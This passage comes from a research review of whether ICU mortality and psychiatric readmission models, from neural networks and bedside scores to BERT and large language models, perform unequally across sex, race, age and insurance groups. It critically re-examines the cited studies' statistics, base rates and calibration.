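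The effect is strongest for a weak model. If, hypothetically, 20% of privately insured psychiatric patients and 15% of publicly insured ones returned within 30 days, a model too weak to flag anyone would be wrong for 20% of the first group and 15% of the second. It would appear biased against privately insured patients even though it made the same prediction for everyone. The psychiatric model was the less accurate of the two, so its results may be closer to this extreme.

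Chen and colleagues mention the difference in base rates but also suggest, as another explanation, that notes lead to better predictions for the group that uses a care setting more regularly. They take this group to be publicly insured patients in the ICU and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. In their own results, however, these two groups had the higher error rates, although regular use might still produce fuller notes.

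The article's discussion does not mention base rates by sex. If women in this cohort died more often than men, that would explain some of the model's higher ICU error rate for women. Other researchers could settle the question with the same data, because MIMIC-III is open to them and the team published its code.

Chen and colleagues list the mortality of each ethnic group in their 2018 paper, which allows a rough check for race. If the model gave patients who died an average risk of 35% and survivors an average risk of 10%, whatever their ethnicity, each death would add an average of 0.65 to the loss and each survivor 0.10. The values in the last column differ between groups only because mortality differs.

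| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Loss expected from mortality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 0.201 |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 0.178 |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 0.174 |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 0.160 |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 0.157 |

The averages of 35% and 10% are invented, but any similar pair would also put "Other" highest, White patients in the middle and Hispanic patients lowest, as in the actual results. The expected gap between the top and bottom groups is more than four percentage points, which could be most of the gap the researchers observed.

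Chen and colleagues report that the model's losses for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, and they single out this pair because the two groups had nearly the same mortality. Something other than the base rate must have made the model less accurate for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, unless the lower loss in the small Hispanic group was due to chance.

The FNR and FPR results also suggest that base rates play a large role in the accuracy gaps. For most groups, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures, as they would if the groups differed mainly in mortality. Asian patients were the exception, with a high FPR and a low FNR. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equal error rates when groups are this small. Even Black patients, the largest of the three named minorities, had only about 250 deaths in the whole data set.

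The researchers also report Brier scores from 0.06 to 0.11 across the five groups and conclude that the model was well calibrated. Differences in mortality between the groups could again explain much of that range. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk would score 0.09 for Hispanic patients and 0.15 for patients in the "Other" group.

### Fifty trials on the same patients

In the 2019 study, each of the 50 test sets held a fifth of the data, so the average patient appeared in about ten of them. Chen and colleagues mention no correction for this overlap. If their software treated the 50 trials as independent, the confidence intervals were only about a third as wide as they should have been (1/√10 ≈ 0.32).

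The 2018 comparison by race was less exposed to this problem. Chen and colleagues ran Tukey's test on results from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part once. Each patient therefore appeared in the test results only once, but any two of the five models still shared three quarters of their training patients.

Confidence intervals that are too narrow make the 2019 study's statistically significant results less certain. The psychiatric insurance gap is the most doubtful because it is based on the smaller data set. The ICU gaps by sex and insurance are based on more patients, but the article gives too little detail to tell whether they would remain significant if the intervals were corrected.

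The results that were not significant would remain so with wider intervals, but that does not mean the model was equally accurate for those groups. Suppose 20% of the psychiatric predictions were wrong and half the 4,214 notes concerned women. Even if the researchers used every note once for testing, the gap in error rates between women and men would have to reach about 2.4 percentage points to be significant. If a tenth of the notes concerned Black patients, the gap between them and everyone else would have to reach about four points. The study could easily have missed smaller gaps.

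The psychiatric data contain about a thousand more notes than patients, so some patients must have more than one. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept each patient's notes together each time they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the model could learn phrases specific to a patient from a training note and then be tested on another note about the same patient. This would make the model look more accurate than it would be for new patients, especially in groups whose members are often readmitted.

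### How others have restated the findings

In WGBH's *fixing bias in algorithms is possible and this scientist is doing it* (2018), a report on a radio interview, Irene Chen recalled her surprise that the ICU model had a higher error for Asian patients than for the rest of the population. In the published comparison, the "Other" group had the highest error. She may have been thinking only of the groups with a specified ethnicity, or of the false positive rate, on which Asian patients stood out.

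Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of AI in health care, including the 2019 one, in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*. They correctly report that Black patients had the highest error rate for psychiatric readmission and that the differences between racial groups were not significant. Their description of "consistent significant gender differences across data sets" is less accurate, because the gap ran in the same direction in both data sets but was significant only in the ICU data. They also give the sample size as 3,202, which is the number of psychiatric patients and excludes the much larger ICU data set.

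In the introduction to their 2024 study of general hospital readmissions, Wang and colleagues write that models for ICU mortality, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks all performed worse in populations with lower socioeconomic status. If public insurance stands for low status, this matches the 2019 study's insurance result for ICU mortality but reverses it for psychiatric readmission, where privately insured patients had the higher error rate.

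In their results for both Maryland and Florida, low-income patients had a higher overall error rate and a higher false positive rate, but the models missed a larger share of readmissions among higher-income patients (a higher false negative rate). The 2019 study reported only overall error, so its psychiatric result doesn't show which insurance group had more of its readmissions missed.

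## Do neural networks trained on vital signs and laboratory values predict ICU deaths less well for women and minorities?

In most studies that compare the sexes, neural networks trained on vital signs and laboratory values predict deaths about as well for women as for men. The results for race vary more. One widely used network ranked Black patients' risks less accurately than White patients' at two hospitals, but tests of other networks and of older bedside scores have not shown the same gap. Much of the evidence comes from a single hospital in Boston, and the test data included very few deaths in some minority groups.

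### One benchmark model at two hospitals

In 2019, Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues published a benchmark, a set of standard prediction tasks on MIMIC-III with reusable code. Its LSTM for ICU mortality uses 17 measurements from the first 48 hours of a stay, including heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and level of consciousness, but not age, sex, race or insurance. Dozens of teams used the benchmark to compare new models without reporting whether predictions were equally accurate for all groups.

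To audit the model in *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) rebuilt and tested it on about 21,100 stays in MIMIC-III. They then ran the finished model on 6,407 stays at Stanford's hospital in California, and finally trained a new copy on the Stanford data.

| | Trained and tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
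|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients who died | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Share of deaths missed | 74.5% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Ranking for women compared with men | No notable difference | No notable difference | Somewhat better |
| Ranking for Black compared with White patients | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
| Ranking for Medicaid compared with privately insured patients | Worse | No notable difference | Worse |

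The researchers compared groups by AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity. They counted a gap as unfair only if a difference in mortality could not explain it. In the Boston test data, 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients died, so mortality can hardly explain the worse predictions for Medicaid patients. Black patients had lower mortality than White patients (9.7% against 11.3%), which the researchers expected to make prediction easier.

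That argument works for AUROC, which in practice is often lower in groups where more patients die, but not for AUPRC. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who die, so lower mortality tends to reduce AUPRC. The AUROC gap is therefore the better evidence that the model ranked Black patients' risks poorly.

Röösli and colleagues plot each group's AUROC but don't give the values, so the size of the gaps is unclear. The Stanford data also included only 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. Most of these stays went into the training set when the researchers retrained the model. If they held back a fifth for testing, the "much worse" result for Black patients is based on about five deaths.

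### Missed deaths and false alarms

The benchmark flags a patient only if the predicted risk is above 50%, so it missed about three quarters of the deaths in Boston. Its accuracy was 89.6%, barely higher than the 88.4% it would have reached by predicting that every patient survives.

Röösli and colleagues report missed deaths only for all patients together. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) break them down by group in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, using the same LSTM on MIMIC-III as a baseline for their own correction method. They chose a cutoff that balances missed deaths against false alarms, and the LSTM then found 61% of the deaths instead of 25%. Its AUROC was 0.86 in both studies, so most of the improvement came from the cutoff.

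With this cutoff, the network missed 39% of the patients who died and wrongly flagged 12% of those who survived. Afrose and colleagues write that missed deaths were 3.14 times higher than missed survivals (false alarms), but this is the ratio of the two error rates. False alarms were more numerous because far more patients survived than died. In 1,000 patients with a mortality of 11.6%, these rates would produce about 45 missed deaths and 110 false alarms.

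The network performed similarly for women and men, but it missed 50% of the deaths among Black patients and 17% among Hispanic patients. Of all the patients it predicted would die, 40% did, but among those under 30 only 9% did.

The figures by race and ethnicity are uncertain. Afrose and colleagues trained the network on 14,681 stays. If they split the rest of the benchmark equally between tuning and testing, the test set contained about 30 deaths among Black patients and eight among Hispanic patients. With 30 deaths, the 95% confidence interval around an FNR of 50% runs from 32% to 68%, which includes the overall rate of 39%. For Hispanic patients, one more missed death would raise the FNR by about 12 percentage points.

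The two studies also do not provide independent evidence of a gap for Black patients, because both tested the same network on largely the same people. The Stanford data are the only separate check.

### Predicted risk at the second hospital

In Boston, the benchmark model slightly underestimated risk, predicting an average mortality of 10.4% when 11.6% of patients died. Its calibration was similar for women and men. It overestimated the risk of Hispanic patients and underestimated that of Medicare patients. The Medicare result may be due to the model not using age as an input, so it predicts the same risk for an 85-year-old as for a 40-year-old with the same measurements, even though the 85-year-old is more likely to die.

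At Stanford, the Boston model predicted an average mortality of 7.0%, but 10.2% of the patients died. Stanford's records were less complete in some respects, with blood pressure readings for an average of 20 of the 48 hours, compared with 43 in Boston.

The model underestimated women's risk more than men's at Stanford, possibly because the gap in mortality between the sexes was larger there. In the Boston data, 13.5% of women and 13.0% of men died, compared with 11.6% of women and 9.2% of men at Stanford. If the model had predicted an average risk of 7% for both sexes at Stanford, its average prediction would have been too low by 4.6 percentage points for women and 2.2 points for men. Retraining the model on Stanford data did not remove the difference in underestimation.

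The retrained model's average predicted risk was closest to the truth for Black patients, the group whose risks it ranked worst.

### Why "generally fair" became "unfair"

Meng, Trinh and colleagues trained five deep-learning models on data from the first 24 hours of 43,005 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV and compared AUROC by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance. In the abstract of their preprint, *MIMIC-IF* (2021), they call the models "generally fair". In the abstract of the journal version, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), they report unfairness instead.

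The accuracy results (AUROC) are the same in both versions, and the results section of the journal article still describes the mortality predictors as "in general fair".

| Model | AUROC, all patients | Lowest group AUROC | AUROC, cancer patients | Lowest group AUROC, cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.726 |
| TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.696 |
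| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 0.778 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

AutoInt uses summaries of each patient's measurements, while the other four models process the measurements hour by hour. When the researchers combined the five models' results, the largest gap between groups was 0.08 for all patients and 0.11 for cancer patients, who had either a blood cancer or a cancer that had spread. The researchers describe the differences by sex and insurance as small. For AutoInt and TCN, the group of cancer patients with the lowest AUROC was also the smallest, so its low score may be largely due to chance.

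All these AUROCs are probably higher than a doctor could expect on the first day, because the models' inputs included chronic illnesses taken from diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign for billing after discharge.

Meng and colleagues also found that the models had lower AUROCs for groups with higher mortality (correlation −0.92). For example, the models were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older patients. In a group with many severely ill patients, the survivors' measurements may be more like those of the patients who die, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

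The journal abstract bases its claim of unfairness on two other findings, both already in the preprint. First, groups differed in how often and how long they received breathing support, which ranged from extra oxygen to a ventilator. According to the preprint, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to receive it and received it for less time. The journal article reports this only for Black patients. Single patients also received less breathing support than married patients, and older patients received more than younger ones.

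Meng and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for how ill the patients were, and they caution that they can't separate discrimination from other causes. The finding concerns how the hospital treated patients and does not show that a model's predictions were less accurate for Black patients.

The models also relied on the ethnicity field more for White patients than for others, and on the sex field more for men than for women, according to estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction. This difference is hard to interpret, because a model can rely on a field more for one group than another and still be equally accurate for both. It could also be partly an artifact of how the categories were numbered. If the software numbered them alphabetically, "White" and "Male" would both have had the highest number, and a method that compares each value with zero would tend to rate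 them as more important.

A newer network on MIMIC-IV also had fairly small differences in accuracy by race. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) used data from the first six hours of the ICU stay to predict death in hospital within 30 days. In a test set of 9,806 patients, AUROC was 0.897 overall and between 0.878 and 0.914 in every racial group. It was lower for patients aged 80 or over, at 0.853.

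### Where two models disagree

When several models have similar overall accuracy, a hospital's choice among them still matters if they perform differently for particular groups. Adu Bonsu looked for such groups in 65,078 admissions from MIMIC-IV and 188,230 from eICU. The main comparison, across 158 subgroups, was between logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

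The random forest and logistic regression were not equally good by the standard Adu Bonsu set in advance, which required a model's AUROC to be within 0.02 of the best model's. The random forest reached 0.802, logistic regression 0.753 and a small neural network 0.762. The results therefore show where a better model and a worse one disagree, which is less surprising than disagreement between equally good models.

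The study ranks subgroups by a vulnerability index, V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS. D is the difference between the two models' AUROCs in the subgroup, divided by 0.30. S measures severity and equals 1 − e^(−3m), where m is the subgroup's mortality. If the AUROCs differ by 0.10 and 10% of patients die, D is 0.33, S is 0.26 and V is 0.19. But a subgroup with 30% mortality would have a V of 0.15 even if both models had the same AUROC, so a high V does not necessarily mean that the models performed differently.

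Adu Bonsu therefore also tested whether the AUROC difference was larger than 0.05. Nine subgroups passed this test. Eight consisted of patients with a heart diagnosis, either all of them or a narrower group such as men or people over 80. The ninth was patients under 40 with no recorded chronic illness. No sex or racial group passed on its own.

Only the full group of 3,386 heart patients was large enough for a reliable result. The random forest predicted 45% mortality for the tenth of these patients it placed at highest risk, but 54% died. Logistic regression predicted 25% mortality for its own highest-risk tenth, but 40% died.

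The other rankings are unstable. The index in the test data had almost no rank correlation (0.03) with the AUROC differences in a separate set of patients. When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, at least one pair of models differed by more than 0.05 in 67 of the 158 subgroups. Two models can also agree about a group and both be wrong, so the absence of a flag for women or Black patients is not evidence that the models are as accurate for them as for other patients.

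### Bedside scores overestimate some groups' risk

The severity scores that hospitals used before neural networks also show gaps between groups. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, 2021) tested three of them on about 166,750 ICU patients. They applied APACHE IVa to patients in eICU, OASIS (a simpler score with ten variables) to those in MIMIC-III, and SOFA (which adds up points for the failure of six organ systems) to both.

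| | Hispanic | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| APACHE IVa: deaths per 100 predicted | 73 | 67 | 76 | 77 |
| OASIS: AUROC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS: deaths per 100 predicted | 64 | 68 | 81 | 95 |

APACHE IVa and OASIS ranked patients about equally well in every group, but they predicted too many deaths, especially among Black patients. In eICU, APACHE IVa predicted that 11.9% of Black patients would die, and 8.0% did. For White patients, the figures were 11.4% and 8.7%. The difference between Black and White patients was statistically significant for both scores. Hispanic patients differed significantly from White patients only on OASIS.

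SOFA gives points instead of a percentage risk, so Sarkar and colleagues compared patients with similar scores. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients in several of the score ranges. This mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic because guidelines in New York and Michigan proposed SOFA cutoffs for deciding who should receive or keep a ventilator. If a hospital had followed them, a Black patient could have lost a ventilator because the score overstated their risk of death.

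The researchers suggest that some patients have different baselines. A person with chronic kidney disease has a high creatinine level even when well, so the same score can reflect a smaller recent decline. Black and Hispanic patients in these databases were also younger, and might have had fewer chronic illnesses that raise the risk of death.

An updated score, SOFA-2, performs more evenly by recorded race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) reports AUROCs in MIMIC-IV from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, and no group differed significantly from White patients. The AUROC was 0.77 for both women and men, but the calibration intercept was 0.12 for women and −0.09 for men. At a predicted risk of 10%, this means mortality was about 11% for women and 9% for men.

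The score was most miscalibrated for the 14.3% of patients whose race or ethnicity was unknown. Their ICU mortality was 14.1%, about twice the overall rate, and their intercept was 0.65. If the score predicted a 10% risk for such a patient, the actual risk would be about 17.5%. Meng and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues left patients of unknown race out of their comparisons, so their results don't show whether the models they tested had the same problem.

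### Which gaps recur?

Studies have not repeatedly found a lower AUROC for women. The largest difference with published figures comes from *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026), in which a mortality model built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.864 for women and 0.877 for men. That difference could be due to chance, even with about 15,700 women and 19,500 men.

| Study | Model and data | Women compared with men | Black compared with White patients |
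|---|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | LSTM, Boston and Stanford | Similar ranking; risk underestimated more at Stanford | Worse ranking |
| Afrose and colleagues | The same LSTM, Boston | Similar | More deaths missed than in the whole test group |
| Meng and colleagues | Five deep models, Boston | Small differences in AUROC | No marked gap in AUROC |
| Sarkar and colleagues | APACHE IVa and OASIS, eICU and Boston | Not compared | Similar ranking; risk overestimated more |
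| *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* | SOFA-2, Boston | Same AUROC; risk underestimated | Similar |

These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, whose 2019 model made significantly more errors for women in MIMIC-III. Differences in mortality are unlikely to explain that gap. In the benchmark's cohort, which also consists of MIMIC-III stays longer than 48 hours, women's mortality was only half a percentage point higher than men's. If false negative and false positive rates were the same for both sexes, this difference would raise women's error rate by at most half a point. The 2019 model used clinical notes, so what clinicians wrote about women could be the cause. The gap could also have been partly chance, because the confidence intervals were probably too narrow.

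There is more evidence that predictions underestimate women's risk, since this happened both at Stanford and with SOFA-2 in Boston. However, the benchmark LSTM was about equally well calibrated for both sexes in Boston, and few of these studies report calibration by sex.

The benchmark LSTM ranked Black patients poorly by risk of death, while APACHE IVa and OASIS ranked them well but overestimated their risk, so correcting one problem would not correct the other.

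In the Boston data, the benchmark LSTM, OASIS and SOFA-2 all overestimated Hispanic patients' risk of death. In eICU, which does not include the Boston hospital, APACHE IVa overestimated Hispanic patients' risk only slightly more than White patients'. The overestimates in Boston may therefore come more from that hospital's patients or records than from the models.

AUROC differs most consistently by age. It was lower for older patients in the two MIMIC-IV studies of neural networks, and the decision-tree model had an AUROC of 0.935 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.826 for those over 80. Age can also distort comparisons by race, because Black and Hispanic ICU patients are younger on average. A model could predict less well for Black patients than for White patients of the same age and still have a similar AUROC for both groups overall.

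Comparisons by sex or race alone can miss differences within a group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) found such differences by dividing an LSTM's test patients by combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance.

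## Do language models that read clinical notes show the same gaps?

Chen and colleagues' 2019 model made more errors for women in the ICU. If the wording of clinical notes explains that gap, language models trained on the same notes should show it too, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they do. The best-known study of a language model on ICU notes counted gaps almost entirely in predictions of diagnoses rather than deaths. Among newer systems, one benchmark found similar accuracy for women and men, and in another study the model missed more deaths among men. Results differed clearly by age in both.

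### BERT on MIMIC-III notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They then froze the network and used its output for 57 prediction tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital from nurses' and doctors' notes from the first 48 hours. It had 15,892 records, and 13.2% of the patients died. The other 56 tasks were to predict each of 28 diagnosis labels, such as pneumonia or "any chronic disease", once from all the notes and once from the first note alone.

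The researchers split long records into chunks and had the model estimate a risk for each. With n chunks, the patient's risk is (highest + average × n/c) ÷ (1 + n/c), where c is a constant they chose for each task. A longer record therefore gives the average more weight. If the highest risk is 60%, the average is 20% and c is 10, the patient's risk is 40% with ten chunks and 30% with 30. The final classifier also used age and three severity scores, including OASIS and SOFA, so the gaps don't come from the text alone.

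For each task, Zhang and colleagues set one threshold for all patients. They compared sensitivity (recall), specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and the share of patients flagged across groups. They used 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate a confidence interval for each gap. In the table, "8 of 13" means that 13 tasks had a significant gap and the group had the higher value in 8 of them.

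| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 8 of 13 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 25 |
| English speakers (compared with others) | 2 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 17 |
| White | 3 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 18 of 22 |
| Black | 1 of 5 | 2 of 11 | 13 of 18 |
| Hispanic | 0 of 7 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 18 |
| Asian | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 0 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
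| Medicare | 28 of 33 | 3 of 48 | 47 of 51 |
| Medicaid | 4 of 20 | 25 of 30 | 6 of 31 |
| Private insurance | 1 of 15 | 39 of 40 | 1 of 41 |

According to the abstract, the gaps often favor the majority group, but for sex that depends on the measure. With 57 tasks, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps. After the researchers corrected for this, only six of the 13 sensitivity gaps between men and women remained, and about two of those favored men. Sixteen specificity gaps remained, and 13 of them favored men. The models' more consistent fault was therefore a higher rate of false alarms for women, although some of these alarms may have been correct. The diagnosis labels come from billing codes, so if doctors had overlooked a woman's heart disease, a model that detected it would have been counted as raising a false alarm.

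All four sensitivity gaps for White patients disappeared and the number for Black patients fell from five to two, but all seven for Hispanic patients and all ten for patients in the "Other" group remained. Zhang and colleagues compared each ethnic group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes a significant result more likely.

The most gaps were between insurance groups, and differences in base rates could explain many of them. Medicare patients are mostly over 65 and tend to have more illnesses. With one threshold for everyone, more of them will score above it, whether or not they have the diagnosis. This raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms, which is the pattern in the table. Privately insured patients show the reverse. Comparing AUROC by group would help separate this effect from poorer prediction, but the tables give AUROC only for all patients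 together.

The same is true of the mortality task, which had an AUROC of 0.867. At most one of the 13 sensitivity gaps by sex can be about death, so the counts are evidence about diagnoses rather than death. They also don't apply to language models that read psychiatric notes.

### What the model associates with men and women

Zhang and colleagues also used a fill-in-the-blank test to find out which associations BERT had learned. They adapted sentences from real notes, such as one introducing a 45-year-old with a history of diabetes, and left out the word for the patient's sex. They then measured the probability BERT gave to a male or female word when the sentence named the illness, and the probability it gave to the same word before the illness was taken into account. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

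For diabetes, the score was 0.205 for male words and −0.865 for female words. If these are natural logarithms, naming the illness multiplied the probability of a male word by 1.23 and that of a female word by 0.42. Before SciBERT was trained on clinical notes, its scores differed significantly between the sexes in two of eight topics. After training, they differed significantly in seven, and male words scored higher in all of them.

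The researchers attribute this to the larger number of men in the notes. They give the example of hypertension, which is about equally common in both sexes in the US population, but 55.8% of the MIMIC-III patients whose notes mention it are men. However, men make up 55.9% of all adult patients in the database, so they are no more likely than women to have hypertension mentioned in their notes. Male words also scored higher for mental illness, where women were the majority, so the number of men with each illness can't be the whole explanation.

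This test measures associations between words, so a model could associate diabetes with men and still predict deaths equally well for both sexes. The paper's opening example also shows word associations rather than prediction accuracy. Before its training on MIMIC-III, SciBERT completed a sentence about a violent patient with "hospital" when the patient was white and "prison" when the patient was Black.

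### Why removing sex from the model changed little

In adversarial training, a second, smaller network learns to predict the patient's sex from BERT's numerical summary of a passage. Training also adjusts BERT to make this adversary's predictions less accurate. BERT must still predict hidden words, which prevents it from discarding all the information in the passage. If the adversary does no better than chance after training, the summary should contain no information about sex that the adversary can use.

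Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced the number of significant sensitivity gaps between men and women from 13 to 9, before any correction for multiple tests. The number of gaps stayed at 20 for specificity and 25 for the share flagged. The AUROC for mortality fell slightly, from 0.867 to 0.860.

BERT's output still contained most of the information about sex after the adversarial training. A new classifier trained to predict sex from that output had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 before the adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the adversary was too weak for a network as large as BERT, which could encode sex in ways that the adversary missed but a new classifier could detect. *Write It Like You See It* showed that notes differ detectably by race, so race may be just as hard to remove. When the team repeated the training for ethnicity, the number of tasks with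 a sensitivity gap rose from five to seven for Black patients and from four to six for White patients.

Removing all information about sex from BERT's output might not have been desirable either. Predictions based on that output would tend toward demographic parity, where both sexes are flagged at the same rate. If an illness is more common in one sex, equal rates mean more missed cases in that sex or more false alarms in the other.

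### Foundation models

Later studies use foundation models, which are networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled data and then adapted to many tasks. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of them on data from the first 24 hours of 73,181 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV. In its main design, separate networks convert vital signs, chest X-rays and radiology reports into numbers, and a logistic regression combines these with demographic data to predict death in hospital.

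Yu and colleagues' best model had an AUROC of 0.878 with vital signs and demographic data. Adding the radiology reports raised it to 0.894. Accuracy was similar for men and women, declined with age and was lower for Hispanic patients. Adding reports and images did not widen the gaps between groups. The paper plots the group results without giving the values, so the size of the gaps is unclear.

Radiology reports describe scans and contain little of what nurses and doctors write about a patient from day to day, so this result doesn't rule out a problem with the notes that Chen and colleagues used.

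Yu and colleagues also asked models such as GPT-4o mini to predict, yes or no, whether the patient would die. The share of correct answers was again similar for both sexes but differed by race and age. The higher death rate among older patients may explain part of the age difference.

Other foundation models learn from coded records instead of text. They treat a patient's diagnoses, drugs and tests as a sequence and learn, for example, to predict the next entry. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with conventional ones on MIMIC-IV and on the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. One of the 14 tasks was to predict death in hospital 48 hours after admission.

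For each task, the researchers ranked the six foundation models and the best conventional model from the smallest gaps between groups to the largest. The foundation models had average ranks between 3.1 and 4.0. The conventional model averaged 6.1 at Columbia and 6.3 on MIMIC-IV, so its gaps were usually among the largest.

This is the best evidence that pretraining on large data sets can narrow gaps, but we can learn little from it about ICU deaths in particular. The ranks are averages over all the tasks and don't show how large the gaps were. The gap that narrowed most clearly was between patients who use health care a lot and those who use it little. Most Columbia patients had no recorded race. The models were also small by current standards, at about 120 million parameters (adjustable weights).

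### Showing the model a similar past case

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, tested Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model with about 32 billion parameters. The prompt for each patient contained measurements, treatments and demographic data from the first day in intensive care, but no clinical notes. The test set had 13,546 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 14.5% died.

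With a basic prompt, the model missed 31% of deaths among men and 22% among women. It also missed a larger share of deaths among White patients than among Black patients. The largest gap was by age, with the model missing 32% of deaths among patients aged 60 or over and 14% among younger adults. Older patients usually have a higher risk of death, so more of them would normally score above a fixed threshold. The model therefore probably underestimated their risk.

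The researchers then changed the prompt without retraining the model. Their method works in five steps:

1. They run the model on training patients and collect about 400 of its mistakes, with roughly two false alarms for every missed death.
2. They change only a patient's age, sex or race and have GPT-4 compare the predictions. If the prediction changes substantially, they label the case as possibly biased. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) describes a similar test, which alters these details in MIMIC-III admission notes.
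3. For each new patient, a program searches the collection for patients of similar age and the same sex and race.
4. It scores how closely their measurements match the new patient's, on a scale where 1 is the best match, and subtracts a penalty for each measurement that falls in a different clinical range. A case needs a score above 0.8.
5. It adds the best match to the prompt, together with what actually happened to that patient. For about 30% of patients no case qualifies, and the model gets a prompt without one.

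For comparison, the researchers also tried simply telling the model not to base its prediction on age, sex or ethnicity.

| Share of deaths missed | Basic prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Shown a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 or over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
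| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Other | 33.6% | 33.2% | 27.5% |

Telling the model to ignore demographics made it miss more deaths in almost every group and widened the gap between White and Black patients. Showing it a similar case nearly closed the gaps between the sexes and between White and Black patients, and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873.

With the new prompt, the gap between White and Black patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, while the share it missed among White patients hardly changed. If Black patients died at the overall rate, about 300 of the 2,073 in the test set died, and the model missed about 16 more of them with the new prompt. It also missed women's deaths more often, although the improvement for men was larger. The researchers don't report false alarms by group, so it is unclear whether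 Black patients and women had fewer of them.

The results also conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang, Long and colleagues report that the case-based prompt found 85% of all deaths, which means it missed 15%. That is impossible if it missed about 26% of deaths among both men and women. Until they resolve this, the near-equal rates are weak evidence that the method works.

### Have larger models narrowed the gaps?

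A model that predicts poorly can still look fair. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and conventional models on predicting discharge within a day and transfer to intensive care. GPT-4 had the smallest gaps by race, sex and age, but its AUROC was only about 0.6, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the conventional models. Even a model that flagged 30% of patients at random would satisfy equalized odds, because every group would have a false negative rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%.

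Language models have since become much more accurate. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 predicted ICU patients' deaths from first-day MIMIC-III notes with AUROCs of 0.908 and 0.898, without training on the hospital's outcomes. GatorTron, a BERT-style model that the researchers trained for the task, reached 0.880.

Zhu and colleagues report that across their tasks, the leading language models were generally fairer by age, sex and race than many conventional models, but that further training on a task sometimes widened the gaps. However, the test set for the first-day notes had only 200 patients, of whom 20 died. If 10 of those 20 were women, one more missed death would raise women's false negative rate by ten percentage points. Also, one of the fairness measures compares how often a model flags each group, and those rates should differ when the groups'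 mortality differs.

The direction of the gaps also varies between language models. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were more likely to predict a high risk of death for African American patients, but correctly predicted a smaller share of the deaths among them. Unless those patients had higher mortality, the extra high-risk predictions must have been for patients who survived. In contrast, Qwen3-32B with a basic prompt correctly predicted a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among White patients.

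These studies don't show that larger or more general models have reliably narrowed the gaps in predicting ICU deaths. Models such as GPT-5 allow a better test because they need no training data from the hospital, so researchers can test them on every patient. Testing on all the Hispanic patients in Chen and colleagues' 2018 data, for example, would roughly halve the margin of error for that group's false negative rate.

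## What is known about bias in psychiatric readmission models?

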